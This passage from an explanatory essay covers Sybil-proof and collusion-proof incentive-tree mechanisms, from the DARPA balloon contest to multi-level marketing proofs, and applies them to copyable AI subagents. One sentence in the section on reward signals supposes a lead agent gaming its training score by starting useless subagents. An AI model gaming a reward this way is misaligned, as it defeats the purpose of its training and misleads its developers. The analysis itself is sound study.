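# Sybil-Proof and Collusion-Proof Incentive Trees for AI Subagents That Can Be Copied

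## Incentive trees, false identities and AI subagents

An incentive tree is a payment scheme that rewards each participant for their own work and for the work of those they recruited, directly or indirectly. The tree shows who recruited whom. The payer, who sets the task and pays the rewards, is at the root. The people the payer invited are on the next level, the people they invited are on the level below that, and so on. In *Fair and Resilient Incentive Tree Mechanisms*, Lv and Moscibroda studied these schemes as a way to draw people into crowdsourcing. The participants can also be AI programs, and one owner can start thousands of them.

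An ordinary refer-a-friend bonus stops after one step. *Towards a Fair Allocation of Rewards in Multi-Level Marketing* (Rahwan, Naroditskiy and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of Dropbox, a file-storage company that offered 500 megabytes of space to each new user and another 500 to whoever had invited them. Whoever had invited the inviter got nothing. An incentive tree rewards that person too, usually with less at each step away from the person who did the work.

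### The balloon contest

In 2009 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, moored ten red weather balloons at undisclosed places around the United States and offered a prize to the first team to report where all ten were. A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) won in 8 hours and 52 minutes. It set aside 4,000 dollars for each balloon and promised 2,000 to the finder, 1,000 to the person who invited the finder, 500 to the person who invited the inviter, and so on, halving each time.

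The team explained this to the public with an example of four friends, which *Recruiting Hay to Find Needles* (Duhaime, Bond and colleagues, 2019) reproduces. Alice joins and gets a personal web link. Bob joins through Alice's link, Carol through Bob's, and Dave through Carol's. Dave spots a balloon and gets 2,000 dollars, Carol gets 1,000, Bob 500 and Alice 250.

Paying Alice, who never looked for a balloon, encourages people to spread the news. Someone who hears of a prize has a reason to keep quiet about it, because anyone they tell might win it first. As Duhaime and colleagues point out, a share in the recruit's winnings weakens that reason. It also makes it worth telling people who would never search themselves but may know somebody who would, which spreads the news from one circle of friends to another. The finder gets 2,000 dollars however long the chain is, so a recruit gains nothing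 by ignoring the friend's link and signing up directly.

The winning team analyzed the incentives in *Time Critical Social Mobilization* (Pickard, Rahwan and colleagues, 2010). If every person has the same tiny, independent chance of finding a balloon, each extra recruit adds to the recruiter's expected earnings, and telling everyone is the best strategy. If the recruits instead share a fixed total chance, each newcomer lowers everybody else's odds. The team showed that everyone recruiting all their friends is still a Nash equilibrium in this case, meaning that nobody does better by being the only one to deviate. The proof needs some assumptions about the social network, mainly that no single person can keep half the population from hearing about the task.

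The scheme recruited almost 4,400 people in about 36 hours, and the deepest recruitment tree had 14 levels. About 56 percent of participants recruited nobody, compared with 91 percent in an earlier study of online recommendations where the reward was a lottery ticket. That comparison is suggestive at best, because a nationwide balloon hunt is more fun to share than a newsletter, and nobody repeated the hunt with a different payment rule. Climate CoLab, an MIT website that collects proposals on climate change, later paid referral chains in the same halving pattern. Of the members who joined through those referrals, 16 percent submitted a proposal, compared with 1.6 percent of other members. This comparison is also weak, because people who follow a link to a contest and then sign up may well have been keener to begin with.

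### Path mechanisms

The balloon scheme is what Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2020), in *Sybil-proof Answer Querying Mechanism*, call a path mechanism. A path mechanism is a rule that pays only the members of the winning chain and bases each member's payment only on its position and the chain's length. The winning chain runs from the payer down to the solver, the participant who completes the task.

So the whole rule fits into one function. Let n be the number of participants on the winning chain, leaving out the payer, and let j be a participant's position, counted from the payer's end. The reward is x(j,n). The solver's reward is x(n,n), and x(1,3) is the reward of the first recruit on a chain of three. The balloon scheme, in dollars, is

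x(j,n) = 4,000 / 2^(n−j+1)

which gives these payments for short chains:

| Chain length n | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2,000 | | | | 2,000 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 2,000 | | | 3,000 |
| 3 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | | 3,500 |
| 4 | 250 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,750 |

The formula uses positions, not names. Each position belongs to an identity, which is a participant as the payer sees it, such as an account, a cryptographic key or a node in the tree. The payer may have no way of knowing whether two identities belong to two people or to one.

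### Posing as several, posing as one

In a Sybil attack, one participant uses several identities. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) recounts that the computer scientist John Douceur described the attack in 2002, and that economists study much the same thing under the name "false-name manipulation".

Suppose that in the balloon contest Alice invited Bob, Bob invited Carol, and Carol found a balloon. If Carol reports it honestly, Alice gets 500 dollars, Bob 1,000 and Carol 2,000. If she instead opens a second account through her own invitation link and reports the balloon from there, the payer sees a chain of four. Carol then collects 1,000 dollars as the inviter and 2,000 as the finder, 1,000 more than she would get by reporting honestly. Alice's reward drops to 250 dollars and Bob's to 500, so three quarters of Carol's gain comes from them. The rest comes from the payer, whose bill rises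 from 3,500 dollars to 3,750.

Pickard and colleagues knew about this weakness. Their data showed no successful attempt to exploit it, and they suspected that the contest had been too short for people to notice the opportunity.

A rule is Sybil-proof if no participant gains by appearing as several identities. Under a path mechanism, fake identities off the winning chain earn nothing, so the only ones that matter are those a participant inserts into the chain at its own position. With m extra identities, the chain grows to n+m and the participant fills positions j to j+m. Sybil-proofness therefore requires, for every j, n and m,

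x(j,n) ≥ x(j,n+m) + x(j+1,n+m) + … + x(j+m,n+m)

Collusion here means several participants posing as one, the reverse of one participant posing as several. In the balloon contest this would lose them money, since Alice, Bob and Carol earn 3,500 dollars between them as three people and would earn 2,000 as one. But other rules reward it. *Mechanism Design for Time Critical and Cost Critical Task Execution via Crowdsourcing* (Nath, Dayama and colleagues, 2012) considers a rule that shrinks everyone's pay as the chain gets longer, x(j,n) = R / 2^(j+n), where R is the payer's maximum budget. If R is 6,400 dollars, an honest chain of three earns 700 dollars in total, with 400 for Alice, 200 for Bob and 100 for Carol. If the three agree to report as Alice alone, the payer sees a chain of one and pays 1,600, so they have an extra 900 dollars to divide.

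Nath and colleagues call this a node collapse attack and say it harms both the payer and the participants. The payer overpays and can't see the network that did the work, which might have been useful for the next task. The participants have to haggle over the surplus. A rule is collusion-proof if no group of participants gains by appearing as one identity. Formally, this is the Sybil-proofness condition with the inequality reversed.

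The same rule is safe against Carol's trick, because with a second account she would earn 50 plus 25 dollars instead of 100. This rule therefore stops Sybil attacks but rewards collusion, the opposite of the balloon scheme. Nath and colleagues proved that no path mechanism stops both if everyone on the chain must receive something.

### Lead agents and their copies

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It reads a task, uses tools such as a file editor or a web search, reads the results, and continues until the task is done. As of late 2026, agents commonly hand parts of their work to other agents. Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) describes subagents as agents that work under a coordinator, each with its own instructions, tools and context window (the text a model can take into account at once).

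Anthropic's *Multiagent orchestration* describes a concrete case, the company's hosted service for agents. A developer sets up a lead agent and lists up to 20 other agents it may call. The list can include "self", which lets the lead hand work to copies of itself. Unless the developer turns the option off, the lead can also define new subagents as it works, and these run on the lead's own model. The lead sends a subagent a task, and the subagent does it in a separate thread with its own conversation history. The lead then reads the subagent's report and decides what to do next, such as asking a follow-up question. For bigger jobs, the lead can write a program that runs many agents in phases and combines their results.

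Here, two running instances of a model are copies of each other if they have the same weights (the learned numbers that determine the model's behaviour). Copies can have different jobs. In one of Anthropic's sample set-ups, the lead runs on Claude Opus 5.5, while a code reviewer and a test writer both run on the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5. The reviewer and the test writer have different instructions but are copies of each other, and neither is a copy of the lead.

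The resulting trees differ greatly from the balloon team's. A lead in this service can have at most 25 subagent threads open at once, and a subagent cannot start subagents of its own, so the tree is one level deep. Other set-ups are far wider. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports an experiment in which one lead and 999 helpers, all running an early version of that model, wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. The lead had instructions to split up the problem and assign the parts. The agents claimed tasks and shared notes through a common database, and submitted finished proofs to a common repository, where a grader checked them.

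Anthropic found in several business deployments that a single agent often did higher-quality work than a team of specialists, frequently at lower cost. The number of agents on a job is thus a design decision made by the operator, the person or firm that runs one or more agents and receives their earnings. One operator may hold many identities. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could establish only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026).

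### What it means to pay a subagent

"Paying a subagent" can mean three different things, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

Payment can mean money that reaches the operator. This already happens in open markets where agents buy services from agents they know nothing about. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) counts more than 160 million payments over x402, a payment protocol for agents, in the year before June 2026, and more than 550,000 agent identities on blockchain-based markets by October. New identities there are cheap, and one client may control several. Such an operator receives the total its identities earn, just as Carol did with her two accounts. The definitions of Sybil-proof and collusion-proof apply directly to this sense of payment.

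It can also mean a budget, an amount the subagent may use up while it works. A developer on Anthropic's service can put a dollar cap on a session, and Anthropic's *Session budgets* specifies that all the session's threads share this cap, with no separate caps for individual threads. Docker, which makes tools for running software, also uses a shared budget by default in its agent system. Docker's *Budget* explains that if each agent had its own allowance, a run could multiply its spending limit by N by starting N subagents. This is the same problem as Carol's second account, with a spending limit in place of a reward. Sharing the budget fixes it, but requires knowing that all the agents belong to the same run. The operator knows this because it set them up, but a payer dealing with strangers' accounts doesn't know which ones belong together.

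The third meaning is a reward signal in training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task and receives a numerical score, and training adjusts its weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) surveys such scores for teams of agents. The clearest public example is Kimi, a model family from the Chinese company Moonshot. Its developers trained a lead agent to direct up to 100 subagents, using a score with one term for running subagents in parallel and another for finishing subtasks. If the score rewarded only parallel running, the lead agent could raise it by starting subagents that do nothing useful. A score is a poor match for a wage, because no agent can save or spend it and it affects the weights, which many copies may share.

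### The question

Suppose a payer posts a task and wants to reward both the agent that solves it and the chain of agents that brought the solver in. An operator can run one agent or a thousand copies of it, and can present them to the payer as one identity or many. Nath and colleagues proved that no path mechanism that pays everyone on the chain can both keep a participant from profiting by splitting into several identities and keep separate participants from profiting by merging. However, they wrote their proof with people in mind, each of whom is one participant with their own interests. Whether it holds for AI agents depends on who counts as one participant when an operator runs many copies, what changes when participants share weights, and what an extra copy costs. It also depends on whether the payer can measure the work itself and ignore positions in the chain, and whether anyone can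 verify which agents belong to whom.

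## Geometric rewards and the gain from duplicates

The balloon team's scheme halves the reward at each step away from the finder. *Mechanisms for Multi-Level Marketing* (Emek, Karidi and colleagues, 2011) studies the general form, in which the reward shrinks by the same factor at every step. It shows which set of properties only such rules satisfy, and whether participants can gain under them by creating false identities.

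In their model, the payer is a seller who wants customers to recommend a product. Each customer buys the product at a fixed price and names at most one earlier customer as the referrer, so the purchases form trees. The seller can pay everyone who has brought in a buyer, directly or indirectly, whereas a path mechanism pays only one winning chain.

### The geometric rule

Let T be the part of the tree that consists of one customer and everyone below that customer, and let R(T) be that customer's reward. The (a,b)-geometric mechanism pays

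R(T) = Σ a^depth · b

The sum runs over everyone below the customer, and depth is the number of steps from the customer down to each person. A direct recruit adds a·b, a recruit's recruit adds a²·b, and so on. The constant a lies between 0 and 1, b is positive, and b + 1 is at most 1/a.

The last condition keeps the seller within budget. Each purchase adds a·b to the reward of the person one step up, a²·b to the reward of the person two steps up, and so on. The condition ensures that these amounts never add up to more than 1, however deep the tree gets. One unit of money is the most the seller will give back per purchase, so at a price of 2, the seller gives back at most half of its income.

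Rahwan and colleagues tried a geometric rule with a = 1/2 on the Dropbox bonus. In their example, one user invites a second, who invites two more. With b = 1, the first user earns 1/2 for the second user and 1/4 for each of the other two, for a total of 1. The second user also earns 1, with 1/2 for each of the last two. The last two earn nothing because they have recruited nobody. Rahwan and colleagues point out that newcomers could find this unfair.

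### Why three properties force a geometric progression

Emek and colleagues put three conditions on every rule they consider. A customer's reward may depend only on the tree below that customer (the subtree constraint). Total rewards must stay within the budget. There must be no ceiling on what a customer can earn, even if each person can directly recruit only a fixed number of people. The third condition excludes an ordinary refer-a-friend bonus, because someone with ten friends could never earn more than ten bonuses.

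They then name three properties that a seller might want. Additivity means that each branch counts separately, so a customer at the top of two trees earns the sum of what each tree would bring in alone. Child dependence means that a customer's reward depends only on the rewards of their direct recruits. Depth-level dependence means that the reward depends only on the number of people at each depth, and not on who recruited whom. They prove that a rule has all three properties if and only if it is geometric.

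Additivity and depth-level dependence together imply that each person at depth k adds a fixed amount, c_k, whatever else is in the tree. No c_k can be zero, because child dependence would then make the amounts at all greater depths zero too, which would cap rewards.

Child dependence then determines how fast the amounts shrink. Suppose a recruit at depth 1 is worth twice as much as one at depth 2, so c_1 = 2c_2. Erin has two direct recruits, who have recruited nobody, so she earns 2c_1. Frank has one direct recruit, who has recruited two people, so he earns c_1 + 2c_2, which is also 2c_1. Erin and Frank each have a recruiter with no other direct recruits. Since Erin and Frank earn the same, child dependence requires their recruiters to earn the same. Erin's recruiter earns c_1 + 2c_2, and Frank's earns c_1 + c_2 + 2c_3, so c_2 = 2c_3.

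The same comparison further down the tree gives c_3 = 2c_4, and so on. Other starting ratios need different numbers of recruits, but the same argument works as long as the amounts are rational. For irrational amounts, the proof also requires that a recruiter's reward vary continuously with the recruits' rewards.

Dropping any one of the properties allows other rules. For example, a rule that alternates between dividing the reward by 3 and by 2 at each step has additivity and depth-level dependence but not child dependence.

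Emek and colleagues suggest that the theorem may explain why pyramid schemes usually pay geometric rewards, but they have no evidence about how the organizers chose their rules. The theorem does show that a seller who insists on all three properties must use a geometric rule and accept whatever weaknesses it has.

### What a chain of duplicates earns

The main weakness is easiest to see in the version that Lv and Moscibroda analyze, where participants can contribute different amounts of work. Their rule multiplies each person's term in the sum by that person's contribution and also counts the participant's own contribution, at depth 0.

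With a = 1/2 and b = 1/4, someone who contributes 2 units of work under one identity earns 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. If they instead sign up twice, with the second identity as a recruit of the first, they can do 1 unit of work under each. The second identity then earns 0.25, and the first earns 0.25 for its own unit plus 0.125 for the second's. The total is 0.625, which is 25 percent more for the same work.

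Longer chains earn more. Splitting the same 2 units evenly over four identities earns about 0.77, and splitting them over ten earns about 0.90. As the chain grows, the total approaches 1, which is twice the honest reward.

As with Carol's second account in the balloon contest, the participant collects a reward meant for recruiters. Their real recruiter now gets 0.1875 instead of 0.25, because half of the work is one step further away. If there is only one recruiter above the participant, half of the participant's gain comes from that recruiter and half from the payer. The payer may not notice, because the budget condition allows for trees of any depth and the total stays within it.

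### When every duplicate has to buy the product

In the original model of Emek and colleagues, everybody in the tree has bought the product, so each extra identity costs the full price of the product. Nobody in the model has any use for a second purchase, which is a reasonable assumption for something like a song. A split is therefore profitable only if the extra rewards exceed the price of the extra purchases.

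This deters customers who have recruited only a few people. Take a = 1/2, b = 1 and a price of 2. A customer with six direct recruits, who have recruited nobody themselves, earns 3. If the customer buys a second identity and places it above the first, the second identity earns 0.5 for the first and 0.25 for each of the six recruits, a total of 2, which only covers its price. With seven recruits it earns 2.25, and the split is profitable. A higher price would only raise the threshold, because geometric rewards have no ceiling and a customer with enough recruits can recover any fixed price.

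In a local split, all of a customer's real recruits stay under one of the customer's identities, as in the example just given. In a general split, the customer can distribute the recruits among several identities. Emek and colleagues call a rule split-proof if neither kind of split is ever profitable, which is Sybil-proofness after accounting for the price of the purchases.

A plain refer-a-friend bonus passes this test. If the seller pays at most 1 for each direct recruit and nothing for indirect ones, an extra identity brings in at most 1 and costs at least 1. So duplicates can be profitable only when the seller also pays for indirect recruits.

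### Two things a split-proof rule cannot offer

Emek and colleagues prove that no rule that resists local splits lets a seller promise recruiters a fixed share of what their recruits earn, even if the share is tiny and applies only to the recruit who earns the least.

Suppose the seller promises 10 percent and the price is 2. Because rewards have no ceiling, some customer earns more than 20. This customer buys a second identity and places it directly above the first. The old identity is the new one's only recruit, and therefore its least rewarded, so the new identity earns more than the 2 it cost. The old identity earns as much as before because nothing below it has changed. With a smaller promised share, only customers with larger rewards would gain from a second identity, but there would always be some.

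This proof relies partly on the subtree constraint. If the seller could pay people less the further they are from the seller, the old identity would lose money when the new one pushed it down a step. Some path mechanisms do this, and *Collusion-proof And Sybil-proof Reward Mechanisms For Query Incentive Networks* (2023) describes a geometric family that includes both a Sybil-proof rule and a collusion-proof one. Emek and colleagues excluded such rules because, if position affects rewards, a customer who hears about the product may put off buying it in the hope of an invitation from someone higher up.

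The second negative result covers many more rules than the geometric ones. A rule is monotone if a customer's reward falls whenever the tree below them loses someone who had recruited nobody, so every recruit adds to the reward. Emek and colleagues prove that no rule can be monotone, additive and split-proof at the same time.

For the proof, suppose a customer, Grace, has four recruits, each of whom has recruited two people, each of whom has recruited two more, and so on. She signs up as three identities, one at the top and two below it, and gives two of her recruits to each of the lower identities. By additivity, the lower identities together earn exactly what Grace earned before. The top identity's reward is extra, but she has to pay for two more purchases. By monotonicity and the absence of a ceiling, that reward grows without limit as the tree gets deeper, so at some depth it exceeds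 the cost of the purchases.

With the geometric rule used above and a price of 2, four levels of recruits are enough to make splitting profitable. Grace has 60 people below her and earns 8. After the split, her lower identities earn 8 in total and the top one earns 5. The extra purchases cost 4, so she gains 1 by splitting.

A seller who wants a split-proof rule therefore has to let some recruits count for nothing, or stop treating each branch separately.

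### Paying for the best split in advance

Emek and colleagues construct a fully split-proof rule by giving customers the profit from splitting without making them split. It builds on a base rule that pays each customer the height of the tallest perfect binary tree that starts at them and fits inside the real tree. In a perfect binary tree, everyone has exactly two recruits except the people on the bottom level, who have none. The full rule pays the customer the most they could have earned under the base rule from any way of splitting, counting the rewards of all their identities minus the price of the extra purchases.

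In one of their examples, with a price of 1, the best split has three identities with base rewards of 2, 3 and 4. The two extra purchases would have cost 2, so the customer receives 2 + 3 + 4 − 2 = 7. In one tree that gives these numbers, the customer has four recruits, who head perfect binary trees of heights 3, 2, 1 and 1. Under the base rule alone, this customer would earn 3 without splitting.

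Splitting cannot increase a buyer's reward, because the payment already accounts for the best split. It is less obvious that the seller can afford these payments, because some buyers now add more than 1 in total to the rewards of the people above them, which on its own would exceed the budget. Most of the proof is an accounting argument showing that other buyers add less than 1, by enough to offset the excess.

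Emek and colleagues admit that the rule is hard to explain to users and gives them nothing for some of their referrals. Lv and Moscibroda add that, depending on how many direct recruits users already have, they may have no reason to look for another. This can happen even in a tiny tree. Suppose that the price is 1 and that a customer's recruits never recruit anyone. The first recruit earns the customer nothing, the second earns 1, the third earns nothing, and the fourth earns 1, so a customer with two recruits would have to find two more to earn anything further.

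### Ignoring the largest branch

The other rule, which is much simpler, pays the ordinary geometric reward but leaves out the largest branch below the customer. A customer with only one direct recruit earns nothing, because that recruit's branch is the largest.

This makes a chain of duplicates worthless, because each duplicate added above the first identity has only one branch below it. With a = 1/2 and b = 1, the customer with seven direct recruits now earns 3 instead of 3.5, and a second identity above the first would cost 2 and earn nothing.

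The protection covers only local splits. Suppose the price is 2 and a customer has 40 direct recruits, none of whom has recruited anyone. Under one identity, the customer earns 19.5. If the customer instead places two identities below the first, each with 20 of the recruits, the lower identities earn 9.5 each and the top one earns 5.5, which leaves 20.5 after paying 4 for the extra purchases. To do this, the customer has to persuade the recruits to join through different accounts, which may be harder if they know the customer by name than if they see only a link.

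The rule also discourages the recruiting that indirect rewards are meant to encourage. Emek and colleagues justify these rewards with a story in which Alice recommends a new song to Bob, an authority on rock music. Bob blogs about it, and many of his readers download it. Alice has recruited only Bob, but she deserves much of the credit. Under this rule, she would get nothing for Bob or his readers unless she also had a second branch, and even then only the smaller branch would count.

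Some of this loss is unavoidable. Under the subtree constraint, a rule that resists local splits cannot pay a customer with a single direct recruit more than the price of the product. Otherwise that recruit could buy a second identity, insert it just above the first, and collect the same reward. Lv and Moscibroda use this argument in their more general model, which allows contributions of any size. A split-proof scheme can therefore reward people who build several branches, but it cannot let anyone profit from a single direct recruit, however good that recruit is.

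Drucker and Fleischer (2012), in *Simple sybil-proof mechanisms for multi-level marketing*, also looked for rules that resist false identities and are easier to use. They point out that a Sybil attack hurts recruiting as well as the seller's profits, because under many rules the people above the attacker have less reason to recommend the product. They published a longer paper, *Simpler sybil-proof mechanisms for multi-level marketing*, the same year. According to Lv and Moscibroda, Drucker and Fleischer's model involves multiple items. If customers can buy several items each, the price deters false identities less, because someone who wants five items anyway can spread them over five accounts at no extra cost. An operator who already runs several agents for other reasons is in a similar position.

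## Why Sybil-proofness and collusion-proofness conflict

The marketing rules in the previous section only address false identities. Stopping real participants from posing as a single participant as well is harder. For path mechanisms, a short proof shows that no rule can prevent both if everyone on the chain must earn something.

### The two conditions as inequalities

As before, x(j,n) is the reward at position j on a winning chain of n identities. Sybil-proofness requires that inserting m false identities never brings a gain:

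x(j,n) ≥ Σ x(j+k, n+m), summed over k = 0, 1, …, m

Now suppose that the chain really has n+m participants, and that those at positions j to j+m pose as one. The payer sees a chain of n, and the group divides x(j,n) among its members. Collusion-proofness requires that this never brings a gain either:

x(j,n) ≤ Σ x(j+k, n+m), summed over k = 0, 1, …, m

Both conditions must hold for every position, every chain length and every m, so they cover recruiters as well as solvers. *Mechanism Design for Resource Critical Task Execution via Crowdsourcing* (Nath, 2012) gives an example of a recruiter who splits under the balloon team's halving rule. Alice recruits Bob, Bob recruits Carol, and Carol recruits Dave, who finds the balloon. Carol earns 1,000 dollars if she uses only her own identity. If she inserts two false identities between herself and Dave, she earns 250 + 500 + 1,000 = 1,750 dollars,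 which is 750 more.

A merger can be profitable without including the whole chain. Under Nath's version of the rule that shrinks everyone's pay as the chain gets longer, Bob, Carol and Dave earn 218.75 dollars between them if they are honest and 500 if they pose as one person. Alice's reward also rises, from 250 dollars to 1,000, although she takes no part.

Some papers use "collusion" differently. In *Prrr* (2025), which proposes a reward scheme for reporting data to blockchains, colluders coordinate but remain separate participants. Collusion-proofness in that sense implies Sybil-proofness, because a well-coordinated group can do anything that one owner's false identities can. When collusion means merging, a scheme can be collusion-proof but not Sybil-proof, as the balloon scheme is.

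### The proof

Suppose a payer promises Alice, Bob and Carol 1 dollar each if they form a chain of three. This promise limits what the payer can offer shorter chains.

On a chain of two, either participant could split in two and turn it into a chain of three. The first participant would then collect the rewards at positions 1 and 2, and the second would collect those at positions 2 and 3. Either split would earn 2 dollars, so the payer must give each participant at least 2 dollars to prevent it. A lone solver could also split and collect both of those rewards, so the payer must give a lone solver at least 4 dollars. But then Alice, Bob and Carol can pose as a lone solver and share 4 dollars instead of 3.

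The extra dollar arises because the Sybil-proofness conditions include Bob's position twice, while the merger includes it only once. The conditions include it twice because the first participant could have split into that position from above and the second from below.

The general proof follows the same steps. Sybil-proofness with one extra identity gives

x(j,n) ≥ x(j,n+1) + x(j+1,n+1)

The same condition applies to each term on the right:

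x(j,n+1) ≥ x(j,n+2) + x(j+1,n+2)

x(j+1,n+1) ≥ x(j+1,n+2) + x(j+2,n+2)

Substituting these two lines into the first gives

x(j,n) ≥ x(j,n+2) + 2x(j+1,n+2) + x(j+2,n+2)

Collusion-proofness for a merger of three gives

x(j,n) ≤ x(j,n+2) + x(j+1,n+2) + x(j+2,n+2)

Both can hold only if x(j+1,n+2) is zero or less. Rewards are never negative, so it is zero. As j runs from 1 to n, j+1 covers every position on a chain of n+2 identities except the first and the last. So on any chain of three or more identities, everyone between the first identity and the solver earns nothing. This contradicts strictly positive pay, the requirement that every identity on the winning chain receive more than zero.

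The two second-stage splits are available to two different participants, and a Sybil-proof rule has to make each split unprofitable. The proof doesn't require both splits to happen at once.

The conflict gets worse on longer chains. Because a lone solver can split repeatedly, a Sybil-proof rule must offer it at least a weighted sum of the rewards on a chain of any length. The weights are the numbers in Pascal's triangle, such as 1, 2, 1 for a chain of three and 1, 3, 3, 1 for a chain of four, and they add up to 2^(n−1) for a chain of n. If the rule pays everyone on a chain of 11 one dollar, it must offer a lone solver at least 1,024 dollars, and the 11 participants could collect that sum by merging.

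*Sybil-proof Mechanisms in Query Incentive Networks* (2013) has a similar problem. It proposes a rule that gives most of the reward to the solver and the solver's direct recruiter. The rule's expected cost grows only with the square of h, the depth of the search, but the payment can grow exponentially with h if the first person asked already has the answer. Participants can therefore gain by colluding, and the paper leaves how to prevent this as an open problem.

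### Mergers of two and mergers of three

A merger of two does not cause the same trouble. It gives the condition

x(j,n) ≤ x(j,n+1) + x(j+1,n+1)

which is the Sybil-proofness condition for a single split with the sign reversed. A rule satisfies both if the two sides are equal, and the smallest rewards that work in the example above have this property:

| Chain length | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Total |
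| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 | | | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

If Bob and Carol merge on the chain of three, the payer sees a chain of two and gives them 2 dollars together, the same as before. Alice's reward rises from 1 dollar to 2, so the extra dollar the payer spends goes to someone outside the group. If Alice joins the group, the group keeps that dollar, which gives the three of them a reason to merge that Bob and Carol alone don't have.

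Halving the rewards again for each extra participant extends this rule to chains of any length. In *Sybil-proof Answer Querying Mechanism*, Zhang and colleagues constructed a family of rules called the double geometric mechanism. These rules pay everyone, resist every Sybil attack and ensure that no pair can gain by merging.

They also proved that if one extra identity never brings a gain, no larger number does, so a payer who wants Sybil-proofness needs to check only single splits. A participant can build any set of false identities by splitting one identity at a time. Each split brings no gain, and it lengthens the chain, which cannot raise the rewards of the participant's other identities. Checking only pairs is not enough for mergers, because a rule can give no pair a gain from merging and still reward a group of three for it, as the table shows.

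### How the theorem developed

Nath and colleagues introduced the node collapse attack to this literature in 2012. They pointed out that it worked against earlier Sybil-proof rules, including Drucker and Fleischer's marketing rule. That rule does resist a narrower form of collusion, in which a group cooperates to create false identities.

*Threats and Trade-Offs in Resource Critical Crowdsourcing Tasks over Networks*, a two-page summary by Nath, Dayama and colleagues, states the theorem without a proof. In their model, one person completes the whole task, and each participant accepts only one invitation. They note that local and general splits, which differ in multi-level marketing, become the same here. A participant gains nothing by distributing recruits among several identities, because only one chain earns a reward.

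The original proof is longer than the one above. Nath and colleagues combined the two inequalities into an equation and compared four cases of it to show that the second-to-last identity on a chain earns nothing. They required both guarantees to hold whatever the other participants do, rather than only in a Nash equilibrium, because a Nash equilibrium assumes that all participants are rational and intelligent, which may not be true of a crowd.

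In 2020, Zhang and colleagues traced the conflict to mergers of three or more participants and worked out which rules remain possible if some participants can earn nothing. They studied only a single question spreading through a tree. *Sybil-Proof Mechanism for Information Propagation with Budgets* (Zheng, Ge and colleagues, 2024) gives this limitation as a reason to study more general networks.

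The short proof comes from *Collusion-proof And Sybil-proof Reward Mechanisms For Query Incentive Networks*. That paper assumes that telling others about the task costs nothing and that the payer chooses the solver with the shortest chain, but the proof needs neither assumption.

The same paper has a further theorem about the solver's reward, and only the first half is right. It states that if a rule is Sybil-proof and pays everyone, the solver's reward cannot rise as the chain gets longer, which follows from the condition for a single split. The second half, which is wrong, states that the reward cannot fall if a rule is collusion-proof and pays everyone. A counterexample is the rule that divides 1,200 dollars equally among everyone on the chain. This rule is collusion-proof because merging never brings a gain. On a chain of three, for instance, two people who merge get 600 dollars instead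 of 800. Yet the solver earns 1,200 dollars alone, 600 on a chain of two and 400 on a chain of three. The mistake does not affect the impossibility theorem.

### Rules that pay only the two ends

If the payer is willing to let some participants earn nothing, both guarantees are possible together. Zhang and colleagues proved that the path mechanisms that offer both are exactly the two-headed mechanisms, which pay only the first identity on the chain and the solver. Such a rule consists of two amounts, a and b, neither of them negative:

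- On a chain of two or more, the first identity earns a, the solver earns b, and everyone between them earns nothing.
- A lone solver, who is both first and last, earns a + b.

To see that no other rule qualifies, take any rule that is both Sybil-proof and collusion-proof. The impossibility proof already shows that the middle identities earn nothing. The two conditions for a single split or merger also combine into an equation:

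x(j,n) = x(j,n+1) + x(j+1,n+1)

For the first identity in a chain of at least two, j = 1 and the last term is a middle identity's reward, which is zero, so x(1,n) = x(1,n+1). The first identity therefore earns the same amount, a, on every chain of two or more. For the solver, j = n and the term x(n,n+1) is a middle identity's reward, which is again zero, so x(n,n) = x(n+1,n+1). The solver therefore also earns a fixed amount, b, on these chains. Setting n = 1 gives x(1,1) = x(1,2) + x(2,2) = a + b.

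Every two-headed mechanism has both properties. A participant with false identities, or a group that wants to merge, occupies an unbroken stretch of the chain. The stretch earns *a* if it contains the first position and *b* if it contains the last. Splitting or merging changes the number of identities in the stretch, but not which ends of the chain it contains, so its total reward stays the same.

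Nath and colleagues had reached the narrower conclusion that only a winner-takes-all rule, where a is zero, survives. Their argument works for the middle of a chain of three or more, but it doesn't show that the first identity on a chain of two earns nothing. A rule with a = 1,000 dollars and b = 3,000 dollars satisfies all the conditions of their theorem and is not winner-takes-all.

In the chain from Alice to Bob to Carol to Dave, that rule pays Alice $1,000, Bob and Carol nothing, and Dave $3,000. If Dave reports the balloon through a second account, his two accounts earn $0 and $3,000. If Carol and Dave pose as one person, they get $3,000 between them, as before. If all four pose as one person, they get $4,000, also as before.

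Bob and Carol, however, have no incentive to pass on the news. Suppose Bob hears about the balloon from Alice and can't look for it himself. He earns nothing whether he keeps quiet or tells Carol and she finds it, so even the effort of writing a message is reason enough to keep quiet. If Bob might find the balloon himself, telling Carol in a race could hurt him, because she may get there first and take the 3,000 dollars. Choosing the solver with the shortest chain would remove this risk, since Bob is closer to the payer than anyone he recruits, but he would still gain nothing by telling her.

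Alice does have a reason to tell Bob, because she earns 1,000 dollars if he succeeds. But she can't count on Bob to tell anyone else, so recruitment is likely to stop after one step. The result is close to an ordinary refer-a-friend bonus.

This conflict isn't a problem for a payer who never needs more than one step of recruitment. The theorem doesn't apply if chains of three cannot arise, because a chain of two has no middle. In Anthropic's hosted service, for example, the lead agent can start subagents but they cannot start their own. Where longer chains can form, the payer can't get the same result by refusing to reward them. A real chain of three would then earn nothing if it reported its true length, so its members would gain by reporting themselves as a chain of two.

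### The premises

The proof does not use a budget limit, so more money would not help the payer. Nath and colleagues mention a budget only in a corollary, which observes that an extra requirement cannot make an impossible task possible. The proof also contains no fact about what a participant is. It would apply equally to people, companies and programs, provided that the following premises hold:

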